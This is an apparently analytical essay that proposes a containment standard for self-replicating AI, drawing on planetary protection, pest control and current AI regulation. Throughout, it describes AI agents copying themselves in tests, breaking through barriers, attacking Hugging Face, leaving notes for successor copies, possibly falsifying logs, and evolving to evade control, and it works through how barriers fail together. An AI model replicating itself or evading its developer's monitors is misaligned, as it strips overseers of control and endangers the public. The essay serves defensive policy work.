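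## What containment standard would follow for AI?

A containment standard for AI based on the practices of space agencies and pest managers would have six parts: categories for different kinds of run, a stated limit on escapes, an approved assurance case before any irreversible step, an officer independent of the project, random checks that measure leakage, and a funded response plan. AI companies and regulators already have versions of some of these. But neither the main European code nor California's law sets a limit on escapes or requires anyone to measure how often barriers fail.

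### What the current rules require

The most detailed rules are in the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), whose safety chapter covers the most capable models. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes the code as a voluntary tool for complying with the EU's AI Act. The code lists self-replication as one possible cause of "loss of control", meaning that people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. Each company defines measurable tiers of capability, decides what risk is acceptable and adds a safety margin, but it can do all this without stating how many escapes it would tolerate.

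The code's security measures are closer to a quarantine. Companies keep a register of every device that stores unreleased weights, set alerts for copying to unapproved devices, and isolate models to make it harder for them to copy out their own weights.

A company is exempt from these measures if its model is less capable than one whose weights anyone can download. The exemption makes sense for theft, because a thief gains little by stealing a model worse than a free one. It makes less sense for escapes, because some open-weight models can already copy themselves to easy targets, and a slightly weaker private model might too. Each extra escape is another chance for a population to establish itself.

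California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) relies mainly on disclosure. It took effect on 1 January 2026, after the governor vetoed a stricter bill in 2024, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). Large developers must publish a safety framework and send summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments to the state's emergency office. An analysis by the California State Assembly puts the threshold for a catastrophe at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from one incident. The listed causes include a model evading its developer's control.

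Developers must also report critical safety incidents. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* says these include a loss of control that causes injury or major property damage, and a model deliberately evading its developer's safeguards. The clause about evading safeguards matters more for replicators, because a worm that spreads quietly may injure nobody for weeks. Stanford Law School's *California's "Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act" Gap Analysis* (2026) calls the law foundational but limited, and asks whether disclosure is an adequate response to catastrophic risk.

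The strictest rule on replication has no legal force. Scientists including Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Andrew Yao agreed to it in Beijing in March 2024, at a meeting of the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS). The *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* rules out AI systems that can replicate or upgrade themselves "without explicit human approval and assistance". Qwen3.6-27B arguably broke this rule in Palisade's test, because a person approved the first step but nobody helped with the rest.

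The Beijing rule forbids the ability to self-replicate. It is hard to show that a model lacks this ability, because a model that fails many tests may still pass the next one. The World Economic Forum (2025) describes a red line against "unauthorized self-replication", which forbids the act instead, so inspectors can at least look for unauthorised copies.

### Why developers stopped tracking replication

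Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy introduced AI Safety Levels in 2023, loosely modelled on the biosafety levels that laboratories use for pathogens. More dangerous models need stronger safeguards, much as Ebola needs a more secure laboratory than yeast. But biosafety levels prescribe equipment and working practices and set no limit on how often a pathogen may escape, and the AI levels also lack such a limit. In October 2024, Anthropic replaced the policy's original threshold for replication with a broader checkpoint for autonomy. Reaching this checkpoint leads to more testing but doesn't automatically trigger stronger safeguards.

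OpenAI made a similar change in April 2025 in its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which separates "tracked" risks, which have thresholds that trigger safeguards, from "research" risks, which OpenAI is still studying. A tracked risk must be plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. OpenAI moved replication to the research group because its account of how replication would cause severe harm was not yet mature enough.

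Fortune (2025) reported that some observers welcomed the emphasis on threats such as replication in OpenAI's new Preparedness Framework. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz objected in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* that it is a mistake to "only defend against moves I can lay out in detail", especially when the threat is autonomous replication.

OpenAI had a reasonable case against a replication threshold in 2025. A threshold that nobody can measure is of little use, and its tracked category for cybersecurity should cover a model that spreads by hacking. But Palisade has since measured replication directly, which weakens the first objection. Planetary protection also treats ignorance differently. Scientists plan to seal samples from Mars because they can't describe how a Martian microbe would cause harm.

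### The six elements

| Element | Status | Closest current practice |
|---|---|---|
| Categories by capability and setting | Partly existing | The EU code has capability tiers |
| A limit on the probability of escape | Inferred from planetary protection | None |
| An assurance case approved before an irreversible step | Proposed by scientists in 2024 | EU companies file a justification but don't need approval |
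| An officer independent of the project | Existing; the power to stop a run is inferred | The EU code separates risk monitoring from research |
| Random checks that measure leakage | Inferred from border surveys | Companies hire teams to attack their defences |
| A funded response plan | Planning proposed in 2024; permanent funding inferred | Companies report incidents |

An AI category could depend on what a model can do and where it runs, much as COSPAR's categories depend on destination and type of mission. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* already sorts agents into three settings, each giving the deploying organisation less control than the one before: one organisation governs all the agents, several organisations share a set of rules, or the agents work on the open internet with nobody in charge.

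The categories below are one way to combine capability and setting.

| What the model can do in tests | No route to outside computers | Can reach outside computers | Weights leave the developer's control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can't copy itself even to easy targets | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Copies itself to easy targets | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Copies itself to well-defended targets | 3 | 4 | 4 |

In Category 1, the developer would only have to keep records. Category 2 would add random checks, and Category 3 would add the limit on escapes and the officer's permission. Category 4 would also require an approved assurance case. This category covers the publication of weights, which nobody can take back, and connected runs of models that could probably survive outside.

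Testers should use a version of the model that rarely refuses, as OpenAI does for its tracked risks, and repeat the tests when the software around the model improves. OpenAI treats any single test result as a lower bound on what a model can do.

### One escape in 10,000 years

Suppose regulators would tolerate an average of one escape every 10,000 years, where an escape means that a working copy ends up on a computer outside the developer's control. If developers together carry out 100,000 risky runs (Categories 3 and 4) a year, they will carry out a billion in that time. The limit is therefore an average of one escape per billion runs.

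The figure of 100,000 runs is reasonable. Anthropic's review alone covered 141,006 runs in which a model could have reached the internet, although many might not count as risky. Because all the runs share one risk allowance, as the early Mars missions did, ten times as many runs would tighten the limit for each run to one in ten billion.

The limit of one escape in 10,000 years is a choice, no better justified than COSPAR's 1 in 10,000. It allows a 1 in 10,000 chance of an escape each year, which is 100 times Europe's one-in-a-million limit for a whole Mars return mission. A sounder limit would depend on R, the average number of new copies each escaped copy makes. If defenders could reliably hold R at 0.5, an escaped copy would lead to only one more in total, on average, and a few escapes a year might be tolerable. Until someone measures R, regulators should start with a strict limit.

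### When barriers fail together

A developer might try to meet the limit with three barriers: an isolated test environment, a filter on outgoing traffic, and a monitor that halts suspicious runs. If each fails once in 1,000 runs and the failures are independent, all three fail together once in a billion runs, which just meets the limit.

Now suppose that 5% of each barrier's failures come from a cause that defeats all three at once, such as a stolen administrator password. Reliability engineers call this share β. If p is the failure rate of one barrier, the chance of an escape is:

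P = βp + [(1 − β)p]³

With p at 1 in 1,000 and β at 5%, the first term is 5 in 100,000 and the second is less than one in a billion. At 100,000 runs a year, there would be about five escapes a year instead of one every 10,000 years. Even if only one failure in a million were shared, the escape rate would be twice the limit.

| Design | Average escapes |
|---|---|
| Three independent barriers | 1 in 10,000 years |
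| Three barriers, 5% of failures shared | 5 a year |
| A fourth barrier with the same shared weakness | 5 a year |
| Three barriers, each ten times more reliable, 5% shared | 1 every 2 years |
| Three barriers, 0.5% of failures shared | 1 every 2 years |
| Three barriers, 5% shared, plus one separate barrier that fails once in 1,000 runs | 1 in 200 years |

The separate barrier helps far more than the others because it still works when the shared cause of failure occurs. But even that design allows 50 times as many escapes as the limit does.

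The 5% is invented, but shared causes of failure are easy to find. All three barriers might run on the same cloud account. An engineer might switch them all off to meet a deadline. A model that is good at hacking might get past all three. OpenAI's framework warns that a model able to bypass isolation and monitoring could undermine the company's ability to manage every other risk.

The roughly two break-ins per 100,000 runs that Anthropic's review found are not reassuring either, because they show that agents can get past the outer barriers. No weights are known to have left, so the break-ins do not count as escapes under the limit.

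A cap on how much data can leave the building is a promising separate barrier. The EU code lists a limit on output rates among its ways to protect weights. If a developer's hardware let out only one gigabyte a day, a model with 244 gigabytes of weights, like Qwen3.5-122B, would need eight months to copy itself out. The cap would protect the developer's own weights much better than it would prevent replication in general, because an agent could still break into an outside computer and download an open-weight model there, as the Claude agents did in Palisade's test.

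Developers could also do fewer risky runs. Cutting them from 100,000 a year to 1,000 would reduce escapes from five a year to one every 20 years with the same barriers.

### What tests can establish

About 3,000 tests without a failure are enough to support a failure rate of one in 1,000 for a single barrier. Shared causes are much harder to measure because they show up only when a barrier fails. If a developer examined 60 failures of one barrier and found that none would have defeated the others, it could be 95% confident only that β was below about 5%. At one failure in 1,000 tests, collecting 60 failures would take around 60,000 tests.

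To show directly that all three barriers fail together less than once in a billion runs, the developer would need three billion runs without an escape, or 30,000 years at the assumed rate. Regulators therefore can't check this limit by counting escapes. They can use it to judge a design, and then enforce looser limits that developers can test, such as one failure in 1,000 for each barrier.

### Who approves, and when

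The rest of the argument belongs in an assurance case, like the one NASA's team planned for Mars Sample Return. An AI assurance case would list every cause that might defeat several barriers, describe what stops each cause, and set conditions for ending the run.

The *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, which came out of the IDAIS scientists' dialogues in Venice in 2024, proposed something close to this. Developers would have to demonstrate to their national authorities that their systems would not cross the red lines. The EU code already requires a written justification, including the foreseeable conditions under which it would no longer hold, but companies need only supply it by the time a model goes on the market. If the AI Office, the EU's regulator, considers a company to be acting in good faith, the company can send the full report up to 15 business days later,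 but it cannot delay the justification.

A late report does little harm if the company can withdraw the model. A company can't withdraw published weights, so the regulator should approve its case before the weights are released. The code calls for a full risk assessment before a model goes on the market and only lighter checks during development, but the July attack on Hugging Face came from a test. Approval should therefore depend on how risky the run is, whether or not the company plans to sell the model.

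Independent reviewers may be hard to find. The code normally requires outside evaluators, but a company that searches and finds none can go ahead after allowing for the extra uncertainty. For a Category 4 step, a shortage of reviewers should be a reason to wait.

The code also expects companies to have at least one senior executive who monitors risk and isn't responsible for research or products. That executive can still lose a dispute with the head of research. Under OpenAI's 2025 framework, a safety group makes recommendations, company leaders can reject them, and a board committee oversees the decisions. A containment officer should be able to stop a run without approval from the people who want it to continue. NASA's planetary protection officer learned about Curiosity's drill bits too late to have them sterilised again, so the officer also needs automatic notice whenever someone waives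 a rule or switches off a barrier.

### Measuring what gets through

Companies that follow the EU code already pay people to attack their systems, and they give the AI Office at least five random samples from each relevant test of a model. Those samples help outsiders understand the test, but they can't measure leakage, because five clean samples rule out only failure rates above about 45%, with 95% confidence.

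An independent team could instead plant harmless escape attempts among ordinary runs, without warning the staff who operate the barriers. It would need to test each barrier separately, because an attempt stopped by the first barrier wouldn't test the others. Suppose the team makes 3,000 attempts against the traffic filter in a year and 12 get through. The filter's estimated failure rate would be 0.4%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 0.2–0.7%. That is clearly worse than the assumed 0.1%, so the officer would suspend risky runs until engineers had fixed the filter.

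Planted attempts test only the methods the team has thought of, so people should also read a random sample of ordinary runs. They might find warning signs such as agents using an unauthorised message board. Reading 3,000 runs at two hours each would take 6,000 hours, or about four people working full-time for a year.

### A response that is ready beforehand

Under the EU code, a company has five days to report that a model's weights have got out, counted from when it learns that its model was involved. California allows 15 days, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. A replicator that doubled every three days would roughly triple in number in five days and multiply 32-fold in 15.

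These deadlines are for filing reports, and a sensible company would act sooner. But other defenders can't look for copies they haven't heard about. For a suspected escape, a first warning within an hour would be more useful than a complete account within a week, even if many warnings turned out to be false.

*Scientists Call for Global AI Safety Preparedness to Avert Catastrophic Risks* (2024) reports that the Venice scientists also called for emergency preparedness. A response plan would name the people who can shut down a data centre's outgoing traffic at night, list contacts at cloud companies, and describe how to recognise the model's files. The responders should rehearse the plan on an isolated network. Their funding should continue even when there have been no recent incidents, since the sterile-fly factories closed when the pest seemed to be gone.

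### Florida's pythons as a legal model

One proposal for covering the cost, from *Python Hunting* (Stone and Stone, 2025), is to regulate abandoned robots and other AI-controlled objects much as Florida regulates dangerous animals. Burmese pythons probably became established in southern Florida after owners released a few pets before 1985. Raccoon and opossum numbers in the Everglades have since fallen by 99%. Florida listed the python among 16 kinds of high-risk reptile in 2021, at least 36 years after the pets were released.

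Stone and Stone propose licensing the inventors, manufacturers and owners of risky machines, and tagging each machine so that officials could trace it. Some machines would need a kill switch or parts designed to wear out. Owners would have to prove that they were still in control, perhaps by giving the machine an instruction on demand. If the machine didn't obey in time, officials could declare it abandoned.

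The owner would pay a licence fee into escrow, and the fee would depend on how hard the machine would be to catch. An owner who disposed of the machine properly would get some or all of the money back. Otherwise the money would go to whoever caught it. Florida already pays its approved python hunters an hourly wage, plus $50 for a python over four feet long, more for each extra foot, and $200 for an active nest.

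The funding idea suits self-copying software well because the money is collected before anything goes wrong. After an escape, the owner of a snake or a robot may be impossible to find or unable to pay. The control test could also work for a company's own agents if officials ran it without notice.

Tags and bounties work less well for software. A program can make a copy without its tag, whereas a robot has one body to label. A bounty for each deleted copy would also reward people for making more copies, which takes almost no effort. It would be safer to pay for the first report of an unknown population, much as software companies already pay for reports of flaws.

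Stone and Stone admit that Florida seems to be losing its fight against the python. When the snakes got loose, the state didn't require tags on captive snakes and had no eradication fund, so this doesn't discredit the proposal. But nobody has shown that these measures would have stopped the invasion.

### What it would cost and who would object

At a rough guess, the checks, the officer's staff and a permanent response team might need 40 people. At $400,000 each, they would cost $16 million a year, or $160 for each of the 100,000 risky runs. Large developers could easily afford that, but a university laboratory with a few hundred runs could not employ such a team alone. Smaller groups would need to share one, as several countries relied on Panama's fly factory.

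Delay would probably cost developers more than salaries would. Under the EU code, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most model evaluations, so an approval based on new tests could take a month or more. Companies would object that less careful rivals could use that month to overtake them. Requiring approval only for Category 4 would limit the delay, and the Venice statement suggests making market access depend on compliance, so that rivals would face the same rules.

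The standard would affect publishers of open-weight models most. Any new model that could copy itself to an easy target would fall into Category 4, and some models available today can already do this. Publishers could fairly argue that releasing another model of the same ability adds little risk, because anyone who wants to build a worm can use the existing one. An exemption for such models would be reasonable if developers compared them with existing models on replication tests and not only on general ability. The exemption shouldn't cover developers' own runs, because each run still adds to the risk of an accidental escape.

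Researchers who study defences might object too, because experiments such as the Toronto worm would count as risky runs. In *Interplanetary Risk Regulation* (2025), Wiener and Hamilton describe the same conflict in space policy, where opponents of strict oversight warn that it will slow progress towards worthwhile goals. Wiener and Hamilton also point out that a rule meant to reduce one risk can increase others. A slow approval process for worm experiments could leave defenders less prepared for a criminal's worm. The Toronto team placed four layers of protection outside the worm's reach, so a regulator could approve that design once and let other laboratories reuse it.

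An escape rate of one in a billion is useful as a design target because a company that adopts it must explain why its barriers won't fail together. A company that can't explain this should assume that its real escape rate is thousands of times higher than the rate it gets by multiplying its test results together. Nobody could verify a rate of one in a billion, so presenting it as a measured escape rate would be false precision.

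## Where does the comparison break down?

The comparison is weakest for barriers, because an AI agent, unlike a spore, can study a barrier and pass on what it learns to other agents. In other ways, AI should be easier to contain than a living pest, because it runs only on machines that people own and can switch off.

| Difference from microbes and pests | Effect on containment | What limits the effect |
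|---|---|---|
| Agents can plan around a barrier | Harder | Some barriers are out of their reach |
| Copies are exact and travel at network speed | Mostly harder | Large models take time to send, and one fix may work on every copy |
| No ocean surrounds the internet | Harder | Some networks have no outside connection |
| Open-weight models are already public | Harder | Defenders can study the same models |
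| AI needs hardware and electricity that people own | Easier | Owners may not notice an infection, or may ignore it |
| People can patch machines | Easier | Many machines never get the patch |
| Computers can log activity | Easier | Someone has to read the logs, and agents may falsify them |
| Developers can alter the model itself | Easier | They can't alter copies that have already left |

### Agents that learn from a barrier

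Suppose a filter lets through one spore in 1,000. If 10,000 spores reach it, about ten get through, and the last spore has the same chance as the first. Now suppose AI agents make 10,000 attempts to get past a barrier with a single flaw, and only one of 1,000 possible attacks exploits it. If the agents share their results so that none repeats a failed attack, they will find the flaw after about 500 tries on average. Unless someone fixes it, the remaining 9,500 or so attempts can all succeed.

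A measured failure rate holds only for agents about as capable and well informed as those tested. Spacecraft engineers can reuse a figure for heat-resistant spores for decades, but an AI developer would have to repeat the measurement for each new model.

Some experts think agents get too much credit when people say they outwitted their barriers. Ortutay (2026), in *Worries about an AI internet takeover gain new urgency among doomsday scenarios*, quotes the computing professor Vishal Misra as saying that OpenAI's agents did what they were trained to do and that the security around them was extremely lax. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, a former OpenAI safety engineer, blames the company for neglecting "very basic engineering practices" that would have prevented the attack on Hugging Face. Both may be right about that attack. But a barrier has to withstand what agents do, whether or not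 they intend anything. Practices that would have stopped these agents also might not stop more capable ones.

### Machines with owners

An AI model can't make the processors it runs on, whereas a rat can build its body from almost anything it eats. The Foundation for American Innovation's *On the Loose* (2026) points out that the weights of the agents that attacked Hugging Face never left OpenAI's hardware, so as a last resort someone could have found the machines. Cutting the power to a building stops every copy running inside it at once, and pest managers have no equivalent.

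This advantage shrinks once copies are on other people's machines, as Conficker's long survival showed. The lack of a natural barrier like the ocean also matters more at that stage. Islands can stay free of rats because few new ones arrive, but Palisade's copies crossed three borders in less than three hours. The 88% success rate for clearing islands may therefore be a fair guide to clearing an isolated company network, but it would be far too optimistic for the open internet.

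Developers can also change a model's tendencies. *Instrumental succession* (2026) explains that natural selection shaped living things to reproduce, while engineers build AI systems. A rat can't be trained not to breed, but GPT-5.4 refused more than half the time when Palisade's researchers told it to copy itself. Refusals are much weaker protection in an open-weight model, because anyone who has the weights can train it to stop refusing.

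### The evolvable-AI paper

Living things often get past barriers without planning to, because they evolve. In a 2026 paper in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, the biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels warned that AI systems may soon do the same. The abstract, as reproduced by The Living Library, defines evolvable AI as systems whose components, learning rules and conditions of use can evolve. The comparison with invasive species comes from the headline of a TechRadar article, *Experts warn 'evolving AI is like an invasive species'*, while the paper's argument about control draws on the example of antibiotics.

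Antibiotics kill susceptible bacteria and leave resistant ones to multiply. In *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, Boudry quotes a paper's conclusion that attempts to control evolvable AI will likewise select for the ability to evade control, "unless 100% efficient". For example, if a defender deletes every copy that an antivirus program detects, the undetected copies remain.

The paper distinguishes a "breeder" scenario, in which people decide which systems to copy, as farmers do with cattle, from an "ecosystem" scenario, in which whatever spreads best becomes common. The Brighter Side of News' *Evolvable AI could push technology into a new phase of evolution* describes the paper's main example of an ecosystem scenario, Tierra, a digital world that Tom Ray designed more than 30 years ago. Small programs in Tierra competed for memory and processor time, and nobody defined what counted as success.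 Parasites evolved that used their neighbours' code for part of the copying work. Hosts then evolved resistance, and new parasites evolved that exploited the old ones.

Tierra is good evidence that software can evolve harmful behavior without anyone designing it. It is weaker evidence of how soon AI worms might do so, because Ray built Tierra for evolution and its programs were tiny.

### Do exact copies evolve?

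Exact copies can't evolve by themselves. *What does evolution need in order to work?* (Ali, 2026) lists three requirements: something must copy itself, the copies must vary, and the differences must affect what gets copied next. The differences must also be heritable. If an AI worm's copies are identical and one survives because it landed on a neglected server, its offspring will be no harder to delete than those of any other copy.

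A countermeasure that works on one copy of an AI should work on a million exact copies running on identical machines. Insects vary, so if one in 100,000 were resistant to a poison, ten in a million might survive it.

But an AI system can make changes and pass them on without altering its weights. The worm that Guan and colleagues tested rewrote its own code, and OpenAI's agents and the copies in Anthropic's experiment left notes for later ones. The evolvable-AI paper adds that systems could inherit learned improvements, merge models, or borrow useful code from elsewhere, much as bacteria pick up resistance genes from other bacteria.

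A simple calculation shows how much this matters. Suppose 1,000 copies escape and defenders hold their reproduction number, R, at 0.5. They make about 1,000 more copies in total and then die out. If one new copy in 1,000 has a heritable change that lets it evade the defenders, one such variant will appear on average. If the variant's own R is 2, it has an even chance of founding a lasting population. In general, the chance that at least one variant succeeds is roughly:

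P = 1 − e^(−u × N × R/(1 − R) × (1 − 1/R′))

N is the number of escaped copies, u is the chance that a new copy is an evasive variant, and R′ is the variant's reproduction number. The table keeps u at 1 in 1,000 and R′ at 2.

| R of the ordinary copies | Ten copies escape | 1,000 copies escape |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.06% | 5% |
| 0.5 | 0.5% | 39% |
| 0.9 | 4% | 99% |

If every copy is exact, u is zero and so is every figure in the table. If copies vary, imperfect control favours evasive ones, as the paper argues, but fast and nearly complete control gives them few chances to appear. The HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, where Szathmáry works, reports the researchers' view that human control over AI reproduction must be "absolute and complete". Such control is impossible for open-weight models that are already public, but the table suggests that much less control can still be useful.

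Nobody has measured u for an AI worm. It could be much higher than in living things, because an agent can change its code on purpose. *Decision pathways for genetically modified phosphate-solubilizing bacteria* warns that if a bacterium's built-in kill switch depends on one gene, mutants without a working switch will almost certainly appear in a population large enough to treat a field. Software can avoid that problem by checking copies for accidental errors, but an agent that can edit its own code might delete the switch. An AI worm's evolution may also slow down, since *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that most AI systems set to improve themselves soon level off.

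The choice of countermeasure also affects what survives. *Understanding and translating evolutionary adaptations in animals exposed to contaminated diets* explains that medical treatments differ in how strongly they select for resistance and in which kind they favour. For an AI worm, searching for one known file would favour altered copies, while cutting power to a whole data centre would stop both altered and unaltered copies.

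Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, propose that regulators assess five properties of the whole system, including the software around the model:

- It can copy itself or start new instances.
- Its prompts, memories, tools or code persist from one copy to the next.
- It has ways to change them.
- Something, such as a benchmark or the need to evade removal, makes some variants more successful than others.
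- It can reach outside resources, such as a web browser or a cloud account.

They also want developers to keep lineage records showing which version came from which. These records would be a useful addition to a containment standard, because a test of copying ability alone wouldn't distinguish a worm with fixed code from one that learns. An escaped worm won't keep lineage records, but defenders could compare recovered copies to see how quickly it was changing.

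### Bred or feral?

Boudry and Friederich argued in *The Selfish Machine* (2025) that AI systems are more like domestic animals than wild ones, because people choose which to keep. They acknowledged that AI systems that reproduce without supervision could be a grave danger. The evolvable-AI paper argued in response that the comparison with livestock is too reassuring. Breeding cows for milk does not make them better at escaping, but developers select AI systems for intelligence, which could help them escape.

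Boudry replied that chess programs have become far better than any human player without becoming harder to control. The example proves little, because a chess program can only choose chess moves, whereas an agent can run commands on a computer. Boudry has a better answer to the claim that open-weight models already form an ecosystem, arguing that thousands of users with different aims still select the models, just as thousands of breeders produced different kinds of dog.

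In *Reply to Boudry*, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) pointed to AI systems that had already copied themselves in experiments. They conceded that this ability did not come from evolution, but argued that it could allow uncontrolled evolution to start. Boudry's account fits today's AI companies better, since they decide which models to train further and which to retire. But it would no longer fit if someone released a worm that could change itself, because nobody would then be choosing which copies survived.

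Boudry thinks such a release will probably happen eventually, and defenders would end up in a long arms race, as they have with computer viruses. One reason he gives is that parasites rarely wipe out their hosts and predators rarely kill all their prey. Invasive species are the exception. Florida's raccoons had no history with Burmese pythons, which have nearly wiped them out in the Everglades.

The two sides also disagree about precaution. Müller and colleagues want governments to plan for the worst outcome that any expert considers possible. Boudry, in *What Does AI Want?*, objects that this ignores the benefits people give up, as when opposition to nuclear power led to more deaths from burning fossil fuels. Yet Boudry supports the ban that Müller and colleagues propose on releasing self-replicating agents into the wild, so the case for the ban does not depend on which side is right about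 evolution.

### Is Mars overprotected?

Some critics of planetary protection think its rules do more harm than the microbes would. Fairén and Schulze-Makuch (2013), in *The overprotection of Mars*, argued that the rules hold back the search for life. According to Scientific American's *Is NASA Too Worried about Contaminating Mars?*, they reasoned that some Earth bacteria have probably reached Mars already, on meteorites or NASA's Viking landers, and that any Martian life would easily fight off invaders poorly adapted to the planet. Fairén also said that protection could double the cost of a mission to look for life. Sinibaldi later gave a figure of about 5% at most for ESA's Mars landers, though it doesn't include baking a whole spacecraft.

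*Nature Geoscience* published a reply, *Appropriate protection of Mars*, the same year. Catharine Conley, NASA's planetary protection officer, told Scientific American that scientists who carry Earth material to Mars risk mistaking it for alien life. Her warning answers the claim that invaders would lose, because even a dying Earth microbe could confuse a test for Martian life. It also partly answers the claim that Earth life is already there, since every new source of contamination makes a real discovery harder to recognise.

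For AI, Conley's argument supports restricting even harmless replication. If no program on a company's network is supposed to copy itself, any copying is suspicious. But if approved agents make 10,000 copies a day and a monitor wrongly flags 1% of them, staff will face 100 false alarms a day. A real escape could easily go unnoticed among them.

The critics' argument about existing contamination resembles the case for exempting open-weight models that replicate no better than those already public. The argument holds only to the extent that new arrivals resemble earlier ones, since a hardy microbe on a new lander could matter even if weaker ones had arrived before it.

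People also disagree about what planetary protection rules are for. The Uehiro Oxford Institute's *Invasion from the blue planet* examines how much value an untouched environment has in itself. Someone who thinks Mars should stay free of Earth life for its own sake would object to contamination even after scientists finished looking for Martian life. Few people would value an internet without self-copying programs for its own sake, so rules for containing self-replicating AI have to be justified by the harm they prevent.

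### Should a species' origin count against it?

In 2011 the ecologist Mark Davis and 18 colleagues argued in *Nature* that conservationists should judge species by their effects rather than their origins. One of their examples was tamarisk, shrubs from Eurasia and Africa. Officials in the American Southwest had spent decades trying to remove them, although an endangered native bird nests in them. Meanwhile, a native insect, the mountain pine beetle, was killing huge numbers of North American trees.

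Daniel Simberloff and 140 other scientists replied in the same journal. They wrote that most conservation biologists don't oppose non-native species as such, and that Davis's group had played down harm that can take decades to appear. The Brazilian pepper tree, for example, was in Florida for many years before it became a serious invader.

Both sides can still agree on a good deal, including that effects are what matter and that removal may be impossible by the time those effects are observed. *Structural and Conceptual Constraints Limiting Biological Invasion Management to Incremental Wins* (2026) treats the outcome of an invasion as the joint product of a species' impact and its spread, so a widespread species that does little damage may deserve less effort than a destructive one just starting to spread.

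Treating all replication as harmful would repeat the mistake that Davis's group described. Cloud services start extra copies of ordinary programs when demand rises, and a company may want its AI agents to do the same. But waiting to judge each replicator until after it had spread would be a much more serious mistake for software whose number of copies doubles every few days.

Screening programs before release is a reasonable compromise, but its value depends on how many harmful programs it catches and how much damage the missed ones could do. Suppose one self-copying program in 100 is harmful, and each harmful one does $1 billion of damage. The expected damage from releasing an unscreened program is $10 million, so a program worth $1 million should not be released. If screening catches 95% of the harmful ones, the expected damage falls to $500,000 and the release is worthwhile. If each harmful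 program could do $100 billion of damage, the same screening would not be enough, because the expected damage would still be $50 million.

### Biodigital agents

In *Modelling the Threat from AI*, Hossaini (2025) proposes judging machines by physical criteria instead of their intelligence or values. Hossaini is most worried about "biodigital agents", machines that seek out energy, maintain themselves and reproduce. Such machines could be invasive without being clever; bacteria, for example, kill more people than smart bombs do. Hossaini recommends engineering standards that stop machines from gathering energy directly from their surroundings, and energy audits to find any that have begun to act like organisms. A "Search for Emergent Agency on the Internet" would look for odd patterns in flows of energy and data, much as astronomers listen for alien radio signals.

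Inspectors can measure physical criteria without having to agree on an AI system's goals, but the energy rule would miss the replicators that researchers have tested. An AI worm runs on electricity that the owner of each infected computer pays for, so it gathers no energy of its own. Hossaini counts bacteria as alive and viruses as not, because only bacteria process energy, and by that test an AI worm is more like a virus. Yet Hossaini also gives smallpox, a virus, as an example of an invader that does harm without intelligence.

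How well energy audits work would depend on the device and where it is. A household that normally uses 10 kilowatt-hours a day might notice a processor drawing 300 watts around the clock, which would use 7.2 kilowatt-hours a day. The same processor would add only 0.003% to the load of a 10-megawatt data centre. A TV box drawing five watts would be hard to notice anywhere.

Hossaini's suggestion to adapt containment methods from epidemiology is more promising. Contact tracing, for example, helped end the Birmingham smallpox outbreak, and network logs could show defenders which machines an infected computer had contacted. If defenders removed a share t of the new copies before those copies spread further, R would fall to R × (1 − t). To bring R below 1, they would need to remove more than half of the new copies if R started at 2, and more than 80% if it started at 5.
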